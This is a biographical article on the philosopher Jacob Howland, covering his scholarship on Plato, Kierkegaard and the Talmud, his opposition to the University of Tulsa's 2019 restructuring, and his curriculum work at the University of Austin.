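# Jacob Howland: his career in philosophy and how he came to write about AI

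## Education, the Tulsa years and the books on Plato, Kierkegaard and the Talmud

Jacob Howland is an American philosopher who writes mainly about Plato and Plato's portrayal of Socrates. He taught at the University of Tulsa, in Oklahoma, for thirty-two years, and from 2022 to 2025 he was provost (chief academic officer) of the University of Austin (UATX), a new private university in Texas. The University of Texas at Austin, a separate public university, now lists him as a Distinguished Visiting Professor in its profile *Jacob Howland*. He entered the debate about artificial intelligence in 2023 with two essays that interpret AI using the Bible, Plato and the early Greek poet Hesiod.

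None of his five scholarly books is about AI, and the last came out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. They show how much weight he will put on a small detail of an old text, and what he thinks a teacher can and cannot do for a student.

### Studies and posts

Howland belonged to the class of 1980 at Swarthmore College and took his doctorate in philosophy at Pennsylvania State University, according to the Berkley Center's *Jacob Howland*, a profile at Georgetown University. The evidence for who taught him at Penn State is weaker. LibraryThing's *Jacob Howland*, a catalogue page that its users edit, names Stanley Rosen and David Lachterman. Boston University's page on Rosen, its late Borden Parker Bowne Professor of Philosophy, confirms only that he held a chair at Penn State before he moved to Boston in 1994. A critic in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review also placed Howland in a "school" of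 Plato interpreters that descends from Rosen and from Drew Hyland of Trinity College. Like Howland, its members read Plato as a great writer as well as a great philosopher, so they expect even minor details of a dialogue to serve some purpose.

Howland was McFarlin Professor of Philosophy at Tulsa by March 2006, when he presented chapters of a new book at an event described in the Berkley Center's *Kierkegaard and Socrates* (2006). By 2011 or so he had also chaired the department of philosophy and religion, and the National Association of Scholars' *Jacob Howland* mentions that he taught in the honors program and occasionally taught ancient Greek. In June 2019 he still signed himself McFarlin Professor in The Nation, where he attacked the restructuring plan Tulsa had announced that spring. By 1 November, when he was a guest on Mosaic magazine's podcast *The Philosopher Who Reads the Talmud*,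 he was emeritus. His thirty-two years of teaching ended around then, so he would have arrived at Tulsa in the late 1980s.

### Two books on Plato

Howland's first book, *The Republic: The Odyssey of Philosophy*, was published in 1993 and again, by another publisher, in 2004. It is about Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates and some companions ask what justice is and whether a just life is better than an unjust one. To find out, they construct a city in words, Callipolis ("beautiful city"), ruled by philosopher-kings. Readers have disagreed ever since about Plato's purpose in describing this city. Howland (2004) argues that Socratic philosophy is by nature unfinished and full of paradox and ambiguity, and that this openness lets each generation take up Plato's questions afresh.

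He later illustrated the ambiguity in VoegelinView's *Glaucon's Fate*, a summary of his fifth book. The *Republic* closes with a myth about Er, a warrior who watches dead souls choose their next lives. One soul, which had been virtuous in its last life only by habit, without philosophy, hurriedly picks the life of a tyrant and then laments the choice. So it seems that everyone needs philosophy. Yet in Callipolis only the rulers may study it, and by Howland's account they get only a part of it, a formal and systematic metaphysics. He thinks the dialogue draws its energy from conflicts of this kind, which Plato leaves unresolved.

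The *Republic* also contains the allegory of the cave, an image Howland would use again when he wrote about AI. Socrates describes people who have sat in chains underground since childhood, able to look only straight ahead. A fire burns behind them, and they see only shadows, which they take for real things. Someone then drags a prisoner up a steep, rough passage into the sunlight, where the prisoner comes to see things as they are and recognises the earlier mistake. As the commentary *Plato's Republic*, from Open Book Publishers, notes, Plato himself says the story is about the effect of education, and of the lack of it, on human nature. The sun stands for the Good, which for Plato is the highest principle of reality and the hardest thing to know.

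*The Paradox of Political Philosophy* (1998) is about the conflict between philosophy and the city, which led an Athenian court to put Socrates to death in 399 BCE. Socrates had angered people by questioning them. He would ask someone who claimed to know what piety was to define it, then draw out the definition's consequences until it failed. In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines piety as what the gods love. Socrates shows him that being loved is something that happens to pious things and doesn't explain what piety is. Howland later defined the practice as the examination of human opinions "before the bar of reason".

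In his 1998 book, Howland argues that Plato staged a second, philosophical trial to judge Socrates better than the court had. He reads the eight dialogues set in the last days of Socrates' life as one continuous work: *Theaetetus*, *Euthyphro*, *Cratylus*, *Sophist*, *Statesman*, *Apology*, *Crito* and *Phaedo*. The first three supply the defence, and in the *Sophist* and *Statesman* a visitor from the Greek city of Elea prosecutes Socrates.

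Howland's evidence includes Socrates' remark that Meletus, one of his accusers, is right to start with the young, as a good farmer tends the young plants first. Howland infers that Meletus must think of human beings as passive and pliant, and pursues the comparison for several pages. The reviewer for the Bryn Mawr Classical Review saw only irony in the remark and called Howland's treatment of it "grotesquely exaggerated".

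That review is hostile throughout, but two of its objections have merit. First, it would be odd for the defence to speak before the prosecution in a trial. Howland's answer was that Plato gives Socrates prophetic powers, so he could reply to charges before anyone brought them. The reviewer objected that this uses the theory to explain away the evidence against it. Second, Plato also weighs the worth of Socrates' mission in dialogues outside the eight, such as the *Symposium*, so that theme cannot distinguish these eight as a trial. The reviewer did allow that the school's way of reading is often illuminating when done well.

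### Philosophy beside faith

Howland's third book, *Kierkegaard and Socrates* (2006), began by accident when, in an idle moment at his office, he took down an unread copy of *Philosophical Fragments*. The Danish writer Søren Kierkegaard had published that work in 1844 under the name Johannes Climacus. Howland writes that it led him to ask how an author who gave his career to promoting Christianity could feel he was the soulmate of a pagan philosopher.

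Climacus first presents philosophy and faith as incompatible. Philosophy assumes that learning is recollection, in which a teacher only reminds the student of truth already in the soul, while faith holds that the truth has to come from God. Howland argues that this opposition is only a starting point and begins to break down almost at once. He cites a line from Plato's *Phaedrus* that Climacus emphasizes, in which Socrates admits that he does not even know himself. Socrates is supposed to represent recollection, yet he cannot recollect the truth about himself. He is driven by *erōs*, a passionate longing for wisdom, which brings him to the edge of something divine that he cannot understand. Because faith is also a passion for what lies beyond the self, Howland concludes that philosophy and faith are siblings.

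Howland finds support in the *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial. In it, Socrates traces his questioning to what the oracle at Delphi said about him. Socrates therefore philosophizes in answer to a god as well as from his own desire.

Edward T. Oakes, in First Things' *Briefly Noted 178*, called *Kierkegaard and Socrates* a fine monograph and the first in English on Kierkegaard's attitude to Socrates. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the argument broadly persuasive but thought Howland had given too little weight to sin. In the *Fragments*, sin is the decisive difference between Socrates and Christianity, because human beings have lost the truth through their own fault and cannot recover it by longing for it. Howland discusses this mostly in a footnote, where he adopts another scholar's view that one cannot take so complete a loss at face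 value. The reviewer replied that many believers do, especially in Kierkegaard's own Protestant tradition. This is a serious gap, because a likeness between Socratic and Christian longing settles little if, on the Christian account, longing cannot recover the truth.

*Plato and the Talmud* (2011) extends the comparison to Judaism. The Talmud combines a code of law, the Mishnah, with a long, free-ranging commentary on it, the Gemara. Howland works mainly with the stories scattered through the Talmud, which scholars call *aggadah*. He argues against Leo Strauss, the twentieth-century political philosopher, who held that "Athens" and "Jerusalem" offer irreconcilable ways of life. For Strauss, the wisdom of the Greek philosophers begins in wonder and leads to independent understanding, while that of the Bible begins in fear of the Lord and leads to obedient love.

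In *Plato and the Talmud*, Howland accepts that the dispute is about how to live, but he disagrees with Strauss about where the two sides differ. He argues that the Greek philosophers did not make up their own law. They looked for an order in nature that they had not produced and let it govern what they did, much as Jews look to the Torah for guidance. He also argues that the rabbis debated and inquired as hard as anyone. He concedes one large difference, that God addresses people and gives them commandments, while nature does neither.

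Howland draws a parallel between the Talmud and Plato's *Republic* on educating the young. The Talmud curses the man who teaches his son Greek wisdom, but Howland points out that the ban covers teaching it to children, not studying it as an adult. He compares this with Rabbi Eliezer's warning against "excessive reflection" in children, and with Socrates' rule in the *Republic* that nobody under thirty should practise dialectic, the art of testing opinions by argument. In both traditions, then, good habits come before criticism. The parallel depends partly on a thirteenth-century scholar, Israel of Toledo, who took "excessive reflection" to mean logic or dialectic. Howland also acknowledges that nobody knows what the Talmud meant by "Greek wisdom".

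His reading of the stories is better supported. He examines five tales from the third chapter of *Ta'anit*, the tractate on ritual fasts, about sages who try to live by the Torah in incompatible ways. They choose differently between study and business, and between acting and holding back. Howland argues that because no reader could imitate them all, the series forces the reader to think, as a Platonic dialogue does. The reviewer of *Plato and the Talmud* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews judged that he had shown this effectively.

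The same reviewer's deeper complaint was that Howland finds reason and faith at work in both traditions but never asks whether "faith" or "piety" means the same thing in each. He assumes a common human background without defending it, and if the words differ in meaning, the likeness may be superficial. Howland himself set a more modest test for the book, which was whether it reveals new levels of meaning in the texts and sends people back to them with fresh questions. Even this critic thought he did well by that standard. Howland continued to interpret the Talmud, and in the 2019 podcast he described a forthcoming essay on the political teaching of a famous Talmudic tale, the Oven of Akhnai.

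### What became of Glaucon

The fifth book, *Glaucon's Fate* (2018), revises the first. Glaucon and Adeimantus were Plato's older brothers, and Socrates spends most of the *Republic* talking to them. Glaucon is clever, brave and hungry for power. In 1993 Howland assumed that Socrates won him over to justice and philosophy. He began to doubt this as he kept teaching the dialogue, and in Swarthmore College's *‘Republic’ Revolution* he credits the decisive push to *The School of History* (2000) by the historian Mark Munn. Munn had suggested that Glaucon died fighting for tyrants.

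The history behind the suggestion is well established. Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BCE, at the end of the Peloponnesian War, and an oligarchy backed by Sparta, known as the Thirty, took power. The Thirty governed for eight months and put about 1,500 Athenians to death. Their leader was Critias, a cousin of Plato's mother, and her brother Charmides held a lesser office. Both men died in 403, when the democrats fought back at the battle of Munychia, in the port district of Piraeus. The *Republic* opens on the road where the battle took place, at roughly the same spot. Polemarchus, who playfully detains Socrates and Glaucon there in the first scene, was later killed by the Thirty.

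The rest is inference. On VoegelinView Howland lists the grounds and calls them circumstantial but suggestive:

- The historian Xenophon, who also wrote about Socrates, testifies to Glaucon's extreme political ambition.
- A lover of Glaucon's, possibly Critias, wrote a poem about his courage in battle.
- Glaucon dominates the *Republic*, which begins at the site of the battle and ends with Er, a brave warrior who fell in combat.
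- Plato does not mention Glaucon among those present at Socrates' trial in 399, which may mean that he was dead.

None of this evidence shows that Glaucon was at Munychia. Many Athenians must have been ambitious and brave without joining the Thirty, and Glaucon could have missed the trial because he had died at any time before 399 or was travelling. The road to Piraeus also has a more ordinary explanation. The Warsaw scholar Dorota Zygmuntowicz (2020), in *Platon i jego bracia* ("Plato and His Brothers"), points to a report by the later writer Aelian that Socrates used to go down to Piraeus to see the plays of Euripides, in a theatre on the hill of Munychia. Howland also takes Glaucon's silence in the *Parmenides*, where he is present, as a sign that he had cooled toward Socrates. Zygmuntowicz is unconvinced, because she finds the discussion too technical to leave an audience much room for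 enthusiasm.

If Munn is nevertheless right, the *Republic* is Plato's attempt, after the fact, to understand how Socrates, the best teacher of the age, lost Plato's brother Glaucon. Zygmuntowicz follows Howland's reconstruction chapter by chapter. In Book I Socrates refutes the sophist Thrasymachus to no effect, so with Glaucon he tries a riskier method. He describes a simple, healthy city, which Howland takes to be his real standard. Glaucon sneers that it is a city for pigs. Socrates then indulges his tastes, and the city grows luxurious, then disciplined and military, until it becomes Callipolis, a city designed to suit Glaucon, where an elite trained in mathematics rules with the help of a founding lie. Socrates wants to bring the young man's ambition into the open and then turn it, in one quick movement, toward philosophy.

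Howland argues that Socrates fails to win Glaucon over to philosophy for two reasons. First, Glaucon is ruled by *thumos*, the part of the soul that loves victory and flares up at an insult, while philosophy needs *erōs*. Second, Socrates never makes clear where philosophy ends and ideology begins. Callipolis resembles the politics of Critias, who believed in rule by experts from above. Howland reconstructs those politics from three of Plato's dialogues and from *Sisyphus*, a poem about the power of religious lies. A listener who already leaned toward Critias's views could take the philosopher-kings as an endorsement, so by trying to persuade Glaucon in terms that appealed to him, Socrates drove him further from philosophy. Howland calls this a tragic error in Aristotle's sense, well meant but ruinous. He still does not conclude that Socrates should have used compulsion, since the souls in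 the myth of Er choose for themselves and a teacher can only help them choose better.

The book came with eleven endorsements, including one from Munn, who was not a neutral judge because the book builds on his hypothesis. Khalil Habib, whose review Paul Dry Books quotes in *The New Criterion on 'Glaucon's Fate'*, thought it among the most interesting treatments of the *Republic* in years. Zygmuntowicz is sympathetic but thinks the argument may be circular, because the hints Howland collects from all over the dialogue are supposed to support Munn's hypothesis but have a definite meaning only for someone who already accepts it. The Bryn Mawr reviewer had made much the same complaint about the philosophical trial.

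Zygmuntowicz also raises the case of Adeimantus, who by Howland's own account did not side with Critias. Adeimantus supports Glaucon throughout, and Socrates praises both brothers for sharpening the problem and addresses his closing moral to both. Zygmuntowicz finds no point in the text where Socrates convinces one brother and loses the other, and she doubts that their lines are too distinct to be swapped. Another scholar, James Kastely, has read the same conversation as one in which both brothers end up persuaded.

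Howland anticipated the worry about proof, writing that he could not say whether he would convince sceptical students of Plato. He defended the hypothesis by what it brings to light, above all the rivalry between Socrates and Critias. He had set himself the same test in *Plato and the Talmud*. This defence gives readers good reason to reread the *Republic* with Munn's idea in mind, but it does very little to show that Glaucon died at Munychia.

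His view of Socrates as a teacher may not depend on the battle. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books, in *Socrates’ Failures*, observed that few scholars think Socrates ever turned his most ambitious companions toward philosophy. Those companions included Critias and Alcibiades, both politicians whom the Athenians blamed for their disasters. Glaucon's shortcomings are plain from the dialogue, whatever happened to him later. The reviewer also raised a difficulty that does not depend on history. Howland explains tyranny by an excess of *thumos* and philosophy by *erōs*, but in Books VIII and IX of the *Republic* Plato portrays the tyrant as *erōs* incarnate. If *erōs* can make a tyrant as well as a philosopher, a lack of it cannot fully explain what went wrong with Glaucon.

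## The dispute over the University of Tulsa's 2019 restructuring

The year after *Glaucon's Fate* came out, the University of Tulsa decided to close the majors that Howland's department taught. The decision was part of True Commitment, a restructuring plan that the president, Gerard Clancy, and the provost, Janet Levit, announced on 11 April 2019. Over the next year, Howland helped lead the opposition and wrote at least six articles against the plan. The articles are detailed, but he was a party to the dispute, and some of his claims conflict with other records.

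### What the plan did

The Collegian, Tulsa's student newspaper, reported in *PPRC announces sweeping department cuts* (2019) that the university would go from 196 degree programs to 112, a cut of a little over 40 percent. Its later explainer, *What exactly was True Commitment?*, breaks the cuts down by college. Arts and sciences would lose 31 programs, engineering and natural sciences 15, and business 10. Law would keep little besides its main degree, and health sciences would lose nothing. Philosophy and religion shrank from two majors to one combined minor. Tulsa also cut Greek, Latin, Russian, theatre and most of the music majors.

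The plan would also dissolve sixteen arts and sciences departments into four divisions, one of them called Humanities and Social Justice, according to *Interdisciplinarity's Shared Governance Problem*, an article by Tulsa political scientist Matthew Hindman for the American Association of University Professors. It would combine business, law and health sciences into a "Professional Super College" and raise the default teaching load from five courses a year to eight.

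Students already at Tulsa or arriving that autumn could still finish their degrees. The administration also pointed out that the affected programs enrolled only 6 percent of students.

### The university's reasons

Clancy defended the plan the next day in a letter to staff, the University of Tulsa's *True Commitment* (2019). He argued that it matched what students had already chosen, with 40 percent in engineering and natural sciences and more than 40 percent in business, health and law. He said the university had let programs multiply without checking whether they attracted anyone, and could not go on being "everything to everyone". He told The Collegian that the number of college students would fall sharply by 2030, and that he wanted students to graduate on time with little debt and a job or a place in graduate school.

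He also cited the Higher Learning Commission, the university's accreditor, whose team had visited in 2018. The team found that some 20 programs had each produced six or fewer graduates a year for three years, and it recommended a regular review process that included a way to close programs. This was a serious reason to act, but the commission wanted the closures to come "through shared governance", and the passages that the university released contain no demand to abolish departments. Levit let professors read the commission's reports only in her office. She said in a September interview with The Collegian, *Administration sits down to discuss changes to True Commitment*, that the first report had recommended a public sanction and that publishing it would have undermined the university's case while it was fighting the sanction. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of True Commitment the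 accreditor required.

In April Clancy said that the university was on solid financial ground and that the faculty committee behind the cuts "did not see money at all", but by September he was describing an "emergency situation". The April statement is hard to believe, because one of the committee's starting assumptions was that Tulsa spent $25,000 on each student and took in $15,000 in tuition. Howland complained that the committee had considered little except cost, and said that it later admitted overstating his department's instructional costs by 40 percent.

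True Commitment would also have saved too little to do much about the emergency Clancy described. The Collegian's *The administrative aspect of True Commitment* reports an internal estimate of $4 million over five years. If that was the total, the plan would have saved less than $1 million a year, while Howland put the university's structural deficit at about $16 million. Salaries are a university's largest cost, and the plan did not dismiss any professors outright.

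### Howland's campaign

On the evening of the announcement, Howland emailed about 50 colleagues and 500 students and alumni to invite them to a meeting the next day. He included a long article he had written about the university. More than 400 people came, and he found himself running the meeting, as he recalled in the Martin Center's *Administrative Hardball at the University of Tulsa*, published that May. A faculty opposition group, Concerned Faculty of TU, grew out of the meeting.

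City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, published the article, *Storm Clouds Over Tulsa*, on 17 April. Howland described the university he had joined in 1988, where professors met to read Heidegger and Montesquieu together and honors students began with Homer. He blamed the deficit mostly on athletics, which received a $9 million annual subsidy, and accused the trustees of cutting teaching instead. Clancy replied that contracts with the athletic conference ruled out quick cuts to athletics. Howland also mocked Clancy's strategic plan for covering how students should feel and not what they should learn. He thought Tulsa was giving up liberal education, the broad study that forms judgement and character, to become "a glorified trade school with a social-justice agenda".

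The magazine version was more cautious than the email. In the email, Howland wrote that Tulsa had undergone "a hostile takeover" and compared the cuts to Stalin's destruction of the peasantry. The magazine version has "what one could call a hostile takeover" and omits the comparison to Stalin.

Asked in The Tulsa Voice's *Identity crisis* whether he feared retribution, Howland replied that the university had already destroyed his department. He asked how he could teach students about Socrates, who died for speaking the truth to those in power, "if I'm not prepared to take a stand on this".

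By autumn he was under investigation. In the Martin Center's *The Intimidation Game*, published on 23 October, he described two ethics complaints against him. One was for using the university's teaching software to direct alumni to a protest website. The other was about a Facebook post on the non-confidential counseling the university had offered to students who were upset, in which he wrote "DO NOT TRUST THEM!" A lawyer hired by the university questioned him for more than an hour, and his own lawyer said for the record that she suspected retaliation. Howland admits to both messages, but the claim that the university was retaliating comes from his side.

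According to the same article, Howland had congratulated two of the student newspaper's reporters on Facebook and said he was proud to have them "on our team", and one of them had "liked" the comment. The university's head of communications then asked for reassurance that the paper was objective. The newspaper's reporting nevertheless gave Clancy and Levit a great deal of space and quoted professors who welcomed the plan.

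Howland reached readers on both the left and the right, and changed his emphasis to suit them. He stressed the social-justice agenda for readers of City Journal, and "crony capitalism under the guise of public philanthropy" for those of The Nation, a left-wing magazine. In The American Mind's *Crackpot Corporatism is Killing the Academy* he combined the two criticisms, calling progressive language the sweet coating on a corporate pill. He also wrote there that his closest allies were a Marxist economist and a leftist professor of theatre.

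### The takeover charge

Howland's most serious allegation was that True Commitment served George Kaiser, a Tulsa billionaire who had made his money in oil and banking. He set it out most fully on 18 June 2019, in The Nation's *Corporate Wolves in Academic Sheepskins*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Kaiser owned 54 percent of BOK Financial, the parent company of the Bank of Oklahoma. He had also founded the George Kaiser Family Foundation (GKFF), a large Tulsa charity.
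2. The bank was the sole trustee of the funds that made up the university's $1.1 billion endowment.
3. In May 2018 Frederic Dorwart, who was both president of GKFF and general counsel of BOK Financial, became chairman of the university's trustees. Janet Levit, whose husband Ken ran GKFF, became provost the same month. Clancy sat on the bank's board, as did two other trustees of the university.
4. Clancy's strategic plan shared GKFF's priorities, such as early-childhood education and health care for poor families. True Commitment favoured fields that were useful to Tulsa's employers, especially cybersecurity.
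5. Once the university had changed in this way, the bank would direct endowment money into those fields. Kaiser would in effect have gained the use of a billion dollars that did not belong to him.

The overlapping posts are a matter of record. More than a year before Howland's article, The Collegian's *Magnifying TU* (2018) mapped most of them from public documents, but stressed that it was not claiming anyone had used them to exert influence. It also showed that some of the ties were older than the supposed takeover. Clancy's predecessor had also sat on the bank's board, and Dorwart was a trustee before he became chairman.

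In October 2019, Howland was still describing the bank as trustee of the whole endowment. He later had to reduce that share, and by 25 March 2020, in the Martin Center's *How Tulsa University Was Turned into Toxic University*, he described the bank as trustee of half.

The evidence for Kaiser's motive is much weaker. In April, Howland at first assumed that Clancy had arranged the appointments of Levit and Dorwart to attract money from GKFF. On 24 April, a computer science professor told him over lunch about a meeting of more than two hours with Kaiser, Clancy and Levit, and said that Kaiser planned to put millions into a program linking cybersecurity with business. Howland concluded that he "had it backward", and that Kaiser had planned the appointments and the restructuring to gain control of the university. The conversation suggests that Kaiser was a rich donor with firm ideas and easy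 access to the president, but it does not show that he wanted the philosophy major closed. The appointments are not evidence for either of Howland's explanations over the other, because they fit both.

The article also contains evidence for a different explanation. A professor at McDaniel College in Maryland had written to Howland that Tulsa's language seemed copied from his own college's plan, the "McDaniel Commitment". This led Tulsa's critics to EAB, a consulting firm that advises universities on reorganization. Hindman later reported that Tulsa's review committee had received EAB pamphlets, including one on a university without departments. He attributes the plan to a cost-cutting template that administrators were adopting elsewhere, and gives Kaiser no role. If McDaniel could arrive at a similar plan, Tulsa could have done so without a billionaire directing it.

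Howland's complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger than the takeover theory and does not depend on it. Dorwart chaired the university while serving as president of a foundation that might fund its new programs and as counsel to a bank that controlled much of the university's endowment. Anyone in that position has divided loyalties, even if he acts in good faith.

The university denied the charge of corporatization but did not address Kaiser's role. Clancy told The Collegian that the changes were better described as organization and that they followed from the accreditor's standards. In The Tulsa Voice's *Revolution by template*, he denied that EAB or any other consultant had "proposed or developed any part of the plan". In The Collegian's *Board rejects faculty senate’s alternative to True Commitment*, Dorwart called the plan "the strong work of the faculty itself".

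GKFF seems never to have publicly answered Howland. Some years earlier, its officers had defended it when a reporter asked whether its investments helped Kaiser's businesses. Dorwart said in Financial Advisor's *Energy Billionaire Exploits Charity Loophole With Boats* that Kaiser's interests in one shared investment were "fully subordinated to the foundation" and that money given to the charity never went back to the donor. Dorwart's answer did not address the university's money.

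Dorwart's claim that the faculty produced the plan is only partly true. Levit said that four of the review committee's twelve faculty members held posts in the Faculty Senate. But all of them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and she conceded that the agreements stopped them from bringing the plan to the senate without permission. Howland overstated his case here too when he wrote in May that the committee included nobody from any of the gutted programs. Levit had told students in April that one member taught anthropology, which was losing its doctorate.

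### Other critics and the votes

The American Historical Association (2019) wrote to Levit on 14 May, objecting to the secrecy and pointing out that Tulsa had not claimed to be short of money. Its main concern was the loss of an independent history department, which it thought would leave historians scattered and unable to offer a coherent course of study. It added that such reorganizations are often more a cause of falling history enrolments than a result of them. Its objections do not rely on Howland's allegations about Kaiser. Hindman takes a similar view in his article, written from inside Tulsa, but he was no more neutral than Howland, since he was president of the university's AAUP chapter.

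Opposition among the faculty was widespread. On 17 April 2019 the arts and sciences faculty voted 89 to 4 not to carry out the changes in the coming year, until its own task force had studied them. The law faculty voted almost unanimously to refuse the heavier teaching loads. In August the Faculty Senate found that the administration had violated its constitution. The trustees then gave the senate about 30 days to design an alternative that saved as much money. The senate proposed closing only half of the threatened programs, and the trustees rejected that plan in November.

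The faculty voted no confidence in Clancy and Levit later that month, by 4 to 1 according to Howland. In February 2020 students voted no confidence in Levit by 802 to 264, according to *A long-overdue, heartfelt thank you to TU alumni and students*, a letter in The Collegian from an opponent of the plan. One arts and sciences senator, however, told the accreditor's representative that the professors who had come to meet him did not represent the whole campus. Still, these margins make it hard to attribute the opposition to a few malcontents. Nobody voted on Kaiser, so the results are not evidence about him.

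### What became of the plan

Clancy resigned on 30 January 2020, citing his health, and Levit became interim president. In *Board Comments to University Changes* (2020), issued that day, the University of Tulsa's board credited Clancy with reversing several years of falling enrolment. But a month earlier, the rating agency Moody's had cut $85 million of the university's bonds to just above junk. Net tuition revenue had fallen by 24 percent between 2015 and 2019. Howland blamed the financial problems on the administration's own spending, but the downgrade also supports Clancy's warning that Tulsa could not carry on as it was.

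The university dropped its plan to abolish departments in 2020, after a faculty task force spent nine months on the idea and produced a 43-page report against it. By the summer of 2021 Tulsa had a new president, Brad Carson, and a new strategic plan. The colleges remained separate, and no tenured or tenure-track professor lost a job through the closures, but many of the degree programs were still closed in 2022.

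In 2023 Tulsa opened an Honors College for the study of great books, with the philosopher Jennifer Frey as dean. Two years later a new provost eliminated her position and the college lost its small seminars, according to *University of Tulsa guts Honors College after successful opening year* (2025), a post on the local blog BatesLine. The university said the student experience would stay the same, but Frey doubted it.

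### The Hillsdale lecture

In its strategic plan, Tulsa looked forward to a "4th Industrial Revolution" of artificial intelligence and "big data prediction". *My University's Plan for a Brave New World*, published in Quillette on 11 January 2020, asks what these technologies mean for philosophy and politics. It argues that only the liberal arts leave room for such questions, and that Tulsa had just eliminated the majors in which students would ask them. Howland probably wrote the essay, since it attacks the same plan on the same grounds as his other articles and uses Plato's cave to explain the purpose of education.

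The earliest criticism of digital technology that can be attributed to Howland with certainty is from a lecture on the crisis of liberal education, which he gave at Hillsdale College in Michigan on 4 February 2020. By then he had extended his account of the takeover well beyond the university. The Hillsdale Collegian's *University of Tulsa prof details its corporate takeover* reports him as saying that education had become "the new oil". He argued that Kaiser wanted to replace the four-year degree with technical courses lasting 3 to 18 months, so that students would have to retrain whenever their skills went out of date. In his view, they would end up "ground down smooth into workers and managers" for a digital system of production. However, True Commitment had kept 112 programs and built a common first year for undergraduates, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to abolish the four-year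 degree.

According to BatesLine's *Jacob Howland speaks at Hillsdale*, Howland also said that GKFF regarded Tulsa as a "beta city", a place for social experiments. The phrase comes from the blogger's summary and may not be Howland's own. One of his examples was a 2017 social impact bond, in which private investors pay for a social program and earn a return if it meets its goals. GKFF was the main funder of the bond, which aimed to keep women out of jail. This shows that the foundation was trying new ways to pay for social programs in Tulsa, but the bond had no direct connection with the university.

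His claims about surveillance centred on Karamay, a city in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the authorities have interned Uighurs and other Muslims. Tulsa's strategic plan had praised Karamay as a "model city for the future". The city was a testing ground for drones, facial recognition and predictive video, which Clancy had commended for "helping law enforcement fight crime and maintain public safety". Howland said Tulsa meant to follow Karamay's example and was already working on drones and data surveillance.

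He had also downloaded a prospectus, which later disappeared from the web, for a "Cyber District" near the campus. The passages that BatesLine reprints describe proposed centres for research, federal agencies, insurance and business, all for defending computer systems against attack, and contain nothing about watching the people of Tulsa. Clancy showed poor judgement about a police state when he praised Karamay, but Howland's evidence does not show that anyone planned to bring its methods to Oklahoma.

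## Building the University of Austin's curriculum, and leaving

Two and a half years after the Hillsdale lecture, Howland was planning the curriculum of the University of Austin (UATX), which had no students yet. The university began in 2021, when a small group met at the Austin home of the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. Lonsdale recalled in *Pano Kanelos Departs UATX* (2025) that they thought higher education was broken and did not want to wait for the old guard to fix it. The other founders were the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Bari Weiss and Pano Kanelos, then president of St. John's College, which is famous for teaching from great books.

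They announced the project on 8 November 2021, with Kanelos as president. He called illiberalism pervasive at Ivy League universities and promised a place that would protect intellectual dissent, according to Quillette's *Is the University Of Austin Betraying Its Founding Principles?* (2025). Texas allowed UATX to award degrees from October 2023. The first class of about 100 undergraduates started on 2 September 2024 with full four-year scholarships from private donors. Governor Greg Abbott welcomed them at the state capitol, as Texas Scorecard reported.

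Howland had joined the University of Austin by 20 September 2022. The notice for a talk he gave that day, Dartmouth's *Designing the College of the Future* (2022), lists him as chief academic officer and director of the Intellectual Foundations program. By August 2024, when he appeared on the interview show Keen On America, he was provost, senior vice president for academic affairs and dean of the program. The University of Texas at Austin lists him as provost and dean from 2022 to 2025, so it may be applying the later titles to his first months. The change from chief academic officer to provost probably meant little, since both titles describe the same job.

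### Intellectual Foundations

Howland ran the UATX core curriculum, which makes up the first two undergraduate years, according to UATX's profile of him. The University of Austin's *Foundational Courses* lists 15 required courses, totalling 54 credits. Judging by the course numbers, students take ten in their first year and five in their second. Two of the courses are in quantitative reasoning, two in science and one in economics, and the other ten are in the humanities and politics. Students then specialize in one of several interdisciplinary centres. Throughout the four years, they also work on a practical project called Polaris.

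The first seminar, "Chaos and Civilization", is about the origins of civilization. Its reading list in the University of Austin's *Required Reading* includes Hesiod's *Theogony* and *Works and Days*, the *Odyssey*, the five books of Moses and Aeschylus's *Oresteia*. Students compare Greek and biblical approaches to chaos, and discuss whether the heroes of these texts bring order or disorder. The year before, Howland had drawn on Hesiod and the Bible in his essays on AI.

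"The Beginning of Politics", a course in the University of Austin's *Intellectual Foundations* series, is even closer to Howland's scholarship. Students read the *Republic*, Thucydides, Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and the Oven of Akhnai, the Talmudic tale in which a majority of rabbis overrules a voice from heaven. They have to identify where the Greek and biblical traditions agree and disagree about political authority. Howland had made a similar comparison in *Plato and the Talmud*.

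The later courses move toward the present. The University of Austin assigns Augustine's *Confessions* and Marco Polo's *Travels* for the course on Christianity and Islam. For "The American Experiment", it assigns Locke, the *Federalist Papers*, Tocqueville, selections from Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King, and Tom Kromer's *Waiting for Nothing*, a Depression-era novel about homelessness.

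The course "Ideological Experiments of the 20th Century" covers Nazism and Soviet Communism, but very little of its reading list is mainly about Nazism. The list, which UATX's Maggie Kelly (2024) gives in *Intellectual Foundations*, has five selections from Marx, followed by many critics of communism and witnesses to it, such as Solzhenitsyn and Czesław Miłosz. The imbalance may reflect one of the course's aims, which is for students to explain why Marxism still attracts people when Nazism does not. The Hertog Foundation lists literary and philosophical responses to the Holocaust and to Soviet totalitarianism among Howland's own research interests.

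One of the program's goals is for students to "understand and appreciate the unique vibrancy" of American government and life. Howland had mocked Tulsa's strategic plan for dwelling on students' feelings. A course that aims at appreciation comes close to the same fault, although students in "The American Experiment" also discuss the country's "great failings".

Students do the reading in advance, discuss it in small seminars, and all attend the same lectures. Once a week each student chooses a short passage from the reading and writes roughly 300 to 500 words about it, explaining, for example, what is strange or surprising in it or how it connects with the rest of the text. Howland reads Plato in much the same way, starting from a small detail. Nobody may use a laptop, tablet or phone in class.

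### What the program was for

Howland explained the program's purpose to the first faculty on 12 August 2024, three weeks before the students arrived. In the speech, published as *A Hard, Gemlike Flame* (2024), he said that teachers must help students "to see things whole" and to develop the virtues of a well-lived life, as well as to reason, calculate, write and speak better. In the language of Plato's cave, he described teaching as the slow work of leading young people into a light in which they can see things as they are. He also warned that smartphones distracted all the students to some degree and that many were anxious.

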